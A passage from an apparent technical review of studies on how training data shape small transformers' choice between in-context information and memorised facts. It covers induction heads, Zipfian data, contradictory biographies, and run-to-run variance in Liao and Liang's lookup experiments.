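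The accounts differ when the right answer can't be copied. In off-by-one sums, for example, 7 never appears as an answer, and the heads that matter carry "add one" instead of a token. Nobody in this debate has run a clean version of the equivalent test on the word grid. A researcher could block one connection, say between "apple" and "bird", in both directions, so that no walk ever crosses it. The two words would still be connected by a three-step path along the other sides of a square. If the model has worked out the grid, it should give "bird" a higher probability after "apple" than it gives to an equally frequent word that is also three steps away but not next to "apple" on the grid. If it only recalls word pairs, it should favour neither word.

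## Small models trained on contradictory statements

Researchers can measure an existing language model's prior answer, but they can seldom tell which training texts produced it. They usually also have only one finished model per training recipe, so they can't check whether a second run would produce the same attention heads. Training a small model from scratch avoids both problems. Researchers can decide how often each fact appears and how often the text contradicts it, watch the heads form, and repeat the run with different random starting weights. But these models are tiny, and their training data is artificial.

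### Learning from the prompt or from the weights

*Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) describes transformers trained to label handwritten characters. Each training sequence contained eight labelled characters and a ninth for the model to label. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could memorise it (*in-weights learning*). In "bursty" sequences, the ninth character also appeared three times among the first eight, so the model could copy its label from the prompt instead.

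The models learned to use the prompt when most sequences were bursty and there were many different characters, each rare. The same conditions weakened in-weights learning, and no model did both well until character frequencies followed a *Zipfian* distribution, in which the $r$-th most common item appears in proportion to $1/r^{\alpha}$. With $\alpha$ near 1, roughly as in natural language, models memorised the common characters and could still learn new ones from the prompt.

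In-context learning can disappear with further training. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained similar models for up to 50 million steps, about a hundred times longer. In-context learning appeared and then slowly faded while the training loss kept falling, even though every training sequence contained the answer. The decline was slower in wider models, and a moderately Zipfian training distribution delayed it.

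Penalising large weights seemed to prevent the loss of in-context learning for as long as Singh and colleagues trained the model. The penalty helped when they applied it to the MLP layers or to the layers that process the images, but not when they applied it only to attention. Earlier work had suggested that MLP layers store learned facts, so the researchers took this as preliminary evidence that memorising competes with in-context learning for space in the model.

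### The same heads on both sides

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) traced the change in a transformer with two attention layers of eight heads each and no MLP layers. The model learned 12,800 characters from sequences containing two labelled characters and a third to label. The third character always matched one of the first two.

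One test is a miniature version of a flipped-label prompt. Suppose training always pairs character X with label 24 and character Y with label 25. The prompt shows X with 25 and Y with 24, then asks for X's label. The context answer is 25 and the prior answer is 24. The model gave the context answer early in training. The strategies behind both answers were present between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, and after that the prior answer dominated.

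The model answered correctly if the right label appeared anywhere in the prompt, even beside the wrong character, but did barely better than chance when that label was missing, so it had not simply memorised the labels. In the flipped prompt, it finds 24, the label X had in training, and copies it. The researchers call this *context-constrained in-weights learning*.

Under both strategies, heads in the second layer attend to a label and copy it, but they use different information to choose the label. Early in training, the first layer contains previous-token heads, so a query for X matches the label that follows X in the prompt, as in ordinary induction. Later, the first-layer heads attend to the label itself, and the query matches the label that was paired with X in training.

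To test this, Singh and colleagues combined weights from different points in training. When they put the final second layer into earlier versions of the model, the versions from after the initial learning phase still behaved as they originally had. Freezing the first layer stopped further changes in strategy. In the finished model, removing the first layer's contribution to the second layer's keys lowered accuracy from 98.7% to 57.5% on prompts that required the learned pairings, where guessing would score 50%. Removing its contribution to the values lowered accuracy to 59.3%.

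An induction head can therefore come to support the prior answer with little change to its own weights. This is one way a head's role could depend on what earlier layers supply, as the reversals in Gemma (2B) also suggested.

The shared second layer also helps explain why in-context learning develops even though the model later abandons it. When the researchers reshuffled the labels in every sequence, so that only the prompt could help, a new model got stuck for a long time. It learned quickly when given the finished second layer from the ordinary run. Second layers from a model that had learned *only* the later strategy also worked, but only if taken between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into its training.

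They summarised the interaction in a small mathematical model with the loss

$$\big(\lVert a^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^*-a\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2+\mu\big)\,\lVert d^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^*-d\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2+\alpha\lVert a\otimes d\rVert^2$$

$a$ stands for the first-layer part of in-context learning, $d$ for the first-layer part of the later strategy, and $b$ and $c$ for the second-layer parts they share. The starred vectors are the targets. The symbol $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the next, so a strategy works only if all its parts are right. The last term, weighted by $\alpha$, penalises having both $a$ and $d$. If $\mu$ is above zero, the loss can reach zero only through the later strategy. But $a$ is faster to learn because it has 20 entries and $d$ has 160. In simulations, $a$ rises first and then fades as $d$ replaces it.

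If $\mu$ is zero, the faster strategy is just as good in the long run and should last. Singh and colleagues imitated this in a real transformer by making the matching character in the prompt the *same drawing* as the one in the question, which makes it easier to find. In-context learning then persisted, and it showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer model either.

### Contradictions in invented biographies

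In *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained 8-layer transformers on biographies of 50,000 invented people, each with a birth date, a birthplace, a university and a field of study. They tested whether the models could recall these facts without help from the prompt, read facts about new people from a prompt, and choose between a learned fact and the prompt when the two conflicted.

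When each document described a person only once, the models learned to recall facts but not to read them from the prompt. When each document instead contained two differently worded paragraphs about each of three people, in shuffled order, the models learned to read facts from the prompt first and to recall them later. If the prompt contradicted a learned fact, these models consistently gave the prompt's answer, although without a prompt they assigned the learned answer an average probability of 0.998.

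The researchers then changed 1% of the facts in the earlier paragraphs at random and left the later ones alone. This made the models switch to the prior answer as their recall improved, probably because copying from the earlier paragraph now predicted the later one correctly only 99% of the time. By the end of training, the models gave learned facts an average probability of 0.997, so memory had become slightly more reliable than the text.

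But these models became much worse at reading facts about people they had not seen in training. Kim and colleagues reduced this side effect by making some people much more common than others in the training text, using a Zipfian distribution with $\alpha=1$.

| Facts changed in earlier paragraphs | 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading accuracy, all people equally common | 31.5% | 16.8% | 14.1% |
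| Reading accuracy, Zipfian frequencies | 84.0% | 63.9% | 57.4% |

When people appeared in the training data with Zipfian frequencies and 1% of facts were changed, the model came to favour the answer it had learned in training for the most common 5% of people, but kept giving the prompt's answer for the rarest 5%. Rare people probably preserve the model's ability to use the prompt because it never learns enough about them to rely on recall instead. Unequal frequencies alone did not produce this pattern, since a model trained without contradictions mostly followed the prompt, however confident its recall was.

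The balance also depends on other settings. With 100,000 or more people, the model never learned to recall facts about them reliably. The same happened when $\alpha$ was 2, because most people then appeared too rarely.

Kim and colleagues also found the heads that contributed most to reading from the prompt and multiplied their outputs by a constant. The table shows how often two models trained on Zipfian data gave each answer when the prompt contradicted what they had learned about people who appeared often in that data.

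| Strength of the heads | No contradictions in training: prior / context answer | 1% contradictions: prior / context answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.0% / 7.0% | 100% / 0% |
| 1 (normal) | 19.5% / 69.5% | 97.0% / 1.75% |
| 2 | 9.25% / 81.75% | 74.75% / 17.5% |

Removing the context heads changed most answers in one model but almost none in the model trained on contradictions, which already gave the answer learned in training. Doubling the heads' strength had a larger effect in the model trained on contradictions, but that model still strongly favored the answer learned in training. The effect of changing a context head therefore depends on how much the model learned to rely on the prompt during training.

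To see whether ordinary language models develop in the same way, the researchers gave versions of Pythia saved during training false capitals for real countries. Models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters first moved towards the context answer and later towards the prior answer. The fully trained Pythia-6.9B gave the prior answer 87% of the time, far more often than on Ortu and colleagues' "Redefine" prompts, so the rate depends heavily on the prompt. Olmo-7B developed similarly. This evidence is only correlational, because nobody varied the contradictions in either model's training text.

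Instruction tuning reversed the preference. After training on the Tulu instruction collection, Pythia-6.9B gave the context answer 78% of the time, up from 5%, and Olmo-7B did so 72% of the time, up from 39%. By contrast, Pandere and colleagues found that tuned models accepted fewer bare falsehoods than their base versions. The two studies used different prompts, models and tuning data, so there is no reason to expect instruction tuning in general to favour either the context or what the model learned earlier in training.

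### Two rules that always agree

Kim and colleagues report single figures and don't show how much results vary between training runs. Liao and Liang (2026), in *Shortcut Before Circuit*, repeated every run three times to measure this variation. In their documents, the conflict is within the prompt. One value for an item appears several times, a new value replaces it once, and the model must give the current value. Items and values are paired anew in every document, so the model cannot have learned the answer in training.

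The new value is always both the latest and the rarest, so a model can solve every training document by taking either the latest value or the rarest one. To distinguish these rules, Liao and Liang keep the first copy of the old value and change the others to the new value. The invented example below shows this edit on a short document; their documents have 45 to 55 statements.

| | Original document | Edited document |
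|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | door colour: red | door colour: red |
| Statement 2 | lamp height: nine | lamp height: nine |
| Statement 3 | door colour: red | door colour: **blue** |
| Statement 4 | door colour: red | door colour: **blue** |
| Statement 5 | door colour: blue | door colour: blue |
| Statement 6 | cup shape: round | cup shape: round |
| Question | door colour? | door colour? |
| Latest value | blue | blue |
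| Rarest value | blue | red |

For each document, they record how the edit changes the log odds of the old value against the new one:

$$\Delta=\log\frac{p_{\text{edited}}(\text{red})}{p_{\text{edited}}(\text{blue})}-\log\frac{p_{\text{original}}(\text{red})}{p_{\text{original}}(\text{blue})}$$

If the model favours rare values, "red" gains and $\Delta$ is positive. If repetition makes a value more likely, "blue" gains and $\Delta$ is negative. If the model uses only the value that came last, $\Delta$ should be zero. $\Delta$ shows which way the odds move, but not whether the answer changes. For example, if the odds of "red" rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, $\Delta$ is about 2.3, although the model still answers "blue".

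The models have 8 layers and 26 million parameters. Liao and Liang combined five repetition counts (from 3 to 16) with five ranges of distance between the last update and the question. They ran each of the 25 combinations three times, and all 75 runs reached at least 99.9% accuracy.

The main result is the *sign fraction*, the share of 400 test documents on which $\Delta$ was positive. It differed by more than 0.3 between runs in 13 of the 25 settings. In the most extreme case, the three runs scored 0.098, 0.477 and 0.977. Taken alone, the lowest and highest runs would have looked like firm evidence for opposite conclusions. Testing more documents would not have revealed the problem, since the uncertainty from the choice of documents was only about 0.025. Repeating a run with the same random seed gave identical training losses, so numerical noise is not the cause.

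The sign fraction can exaggerate these differences because it counts a tiny shift the same as a large one. With three repetitions and a medium distance, for example, one run scored 0.126 and another 0.972. In the first, the median $\Delta$ was −0.087, which lowers the odds of the old value by only about 8%. In the second, it was 1.964, which multiplies those odds by about seven. This suggests that repetition barely affects the first model while the second strongly favors rare values, not that the two follow opposite rules. The difference is still large for models that have the same accuracy and were trained on the same kind of text.

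### A shortcut with a predictable end

Before they learned to look up the right item, many models went through a phase in which they could do well by copying from a fixed position. Every statement is four tokens long, so if $D$ statements separate the update from the question, the right value is $4D+6$ tokens from the end of the document, whatever the document's length. A model that always copies from the same distance from the end is right whenever $D$ has the matching value, so its accuracy is one third if $D$ is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3. Two models in a preliminary setting with only two repetitions stayed at 32.5%, just below this limit.

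The end of this early phase varied far less than the sign fraction. Liao and Liang located it where the training loss fell most steeply on logarithmic scales. Each entry in the table's last three rows is an average over the five distances, excluding three runs in the third set where the method failed.

| Repetitions of the old value | 3 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign fraction, average of all runs | 0.479 | 0.768 | 0.858 | 0.962 | 0.879 |
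| Training step of the change, first set of runs | 5,500 | 1,740 | 740 | 400 | 400 |
| Second set | 6,100 | 2,660 | 1,180 | 420 | 400 |
| Third set | 4,220 | 1,960 | 820 | 400 | 375 |

More repetition made the models learn the lookup sooner in all three sets, at least up to 12 repetitions. But these learning times are averages over five settings, which makes the comparison with the sign fraction somewhat uneven. In one setting, the change came at step 3,400 in one run and at step 9,600 in another. The sign fraction also looks more orderly when averaged, rising with repetition up to 12. Even so, its averages for three repetitions ranged from 0.270 to 0.630 across the three sets, and only some of its increases appeared in every set.

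Measuring during the early phase can also mislead a researcher. In 32 of the 75 runs, the last measurement before the change gave a sign fraction below 0.20. These models could not yet look up an item at all, but their scores would look like a strong preference for repeated values. Waiting until the lookup works doesn't fully solve the problem. One model had learned the lookup by step 5,000 and still scored 0.34 at step 10,000, then 0.86 at step 12,000, with perfect accuracy throughout.

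### What training data can settle

Liao and Liang conclude that training data determine when a mechanism appears but not which one. If two rules give the same answer on every training document, the loss does not favor either, and which one a model learns can depend on its random starting weights or the order of its data. The trained networks themselves differ in this case, whereas Méloux and colleagues found that several circuits can explain one trained network.

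The conclusion is too broad as a general statement about training data. Kim and colleagues reversed a model's preference by contradicting 1% of the facts in earlier paragraphs, which made copying and recall lead to different predictions. In their biographies without contradictions, copying and recall gave the same answer once a fact was well learned, yet the models consistently followed the prompt, so agreement during training doesn't always leave the result to chance. This may be because the models learned to copy first, and switching to recall would then have done little to improve their predictions. The order in which a model learns two rules can favour one of them even if both end up equally accurate.

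A direct test would add a small share of documents in which the latest value is not the rarest, then check whether repeated runs become more alike. Liao and Liang acknowledge that they have no such comparison, because the two rules agree in all their settings. Doubling the training schedule raised the sign fraction in one setting from 0.354 to 0.907, so some of the variation between runs may come from models that were still changing when training stopped.

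The study covers one artificial language and one type of small transformer. Models with 4 and 12 layers showed a similar order of learning times and similarly unstable sign fractions. The study's conflicts are all within the prompt, so it can't show whether the balance between a prompt and learned facts would vary as much between runs. This question is mostly untested in larger models. Ye and colleagues found function induction heads in four released models, which differ in architecture, training data and random starting weights. Any of these could explain the differences between the models' circuits, such as Llama-2's drift towards "+2", and separating their effects would require several training runs of the same model.
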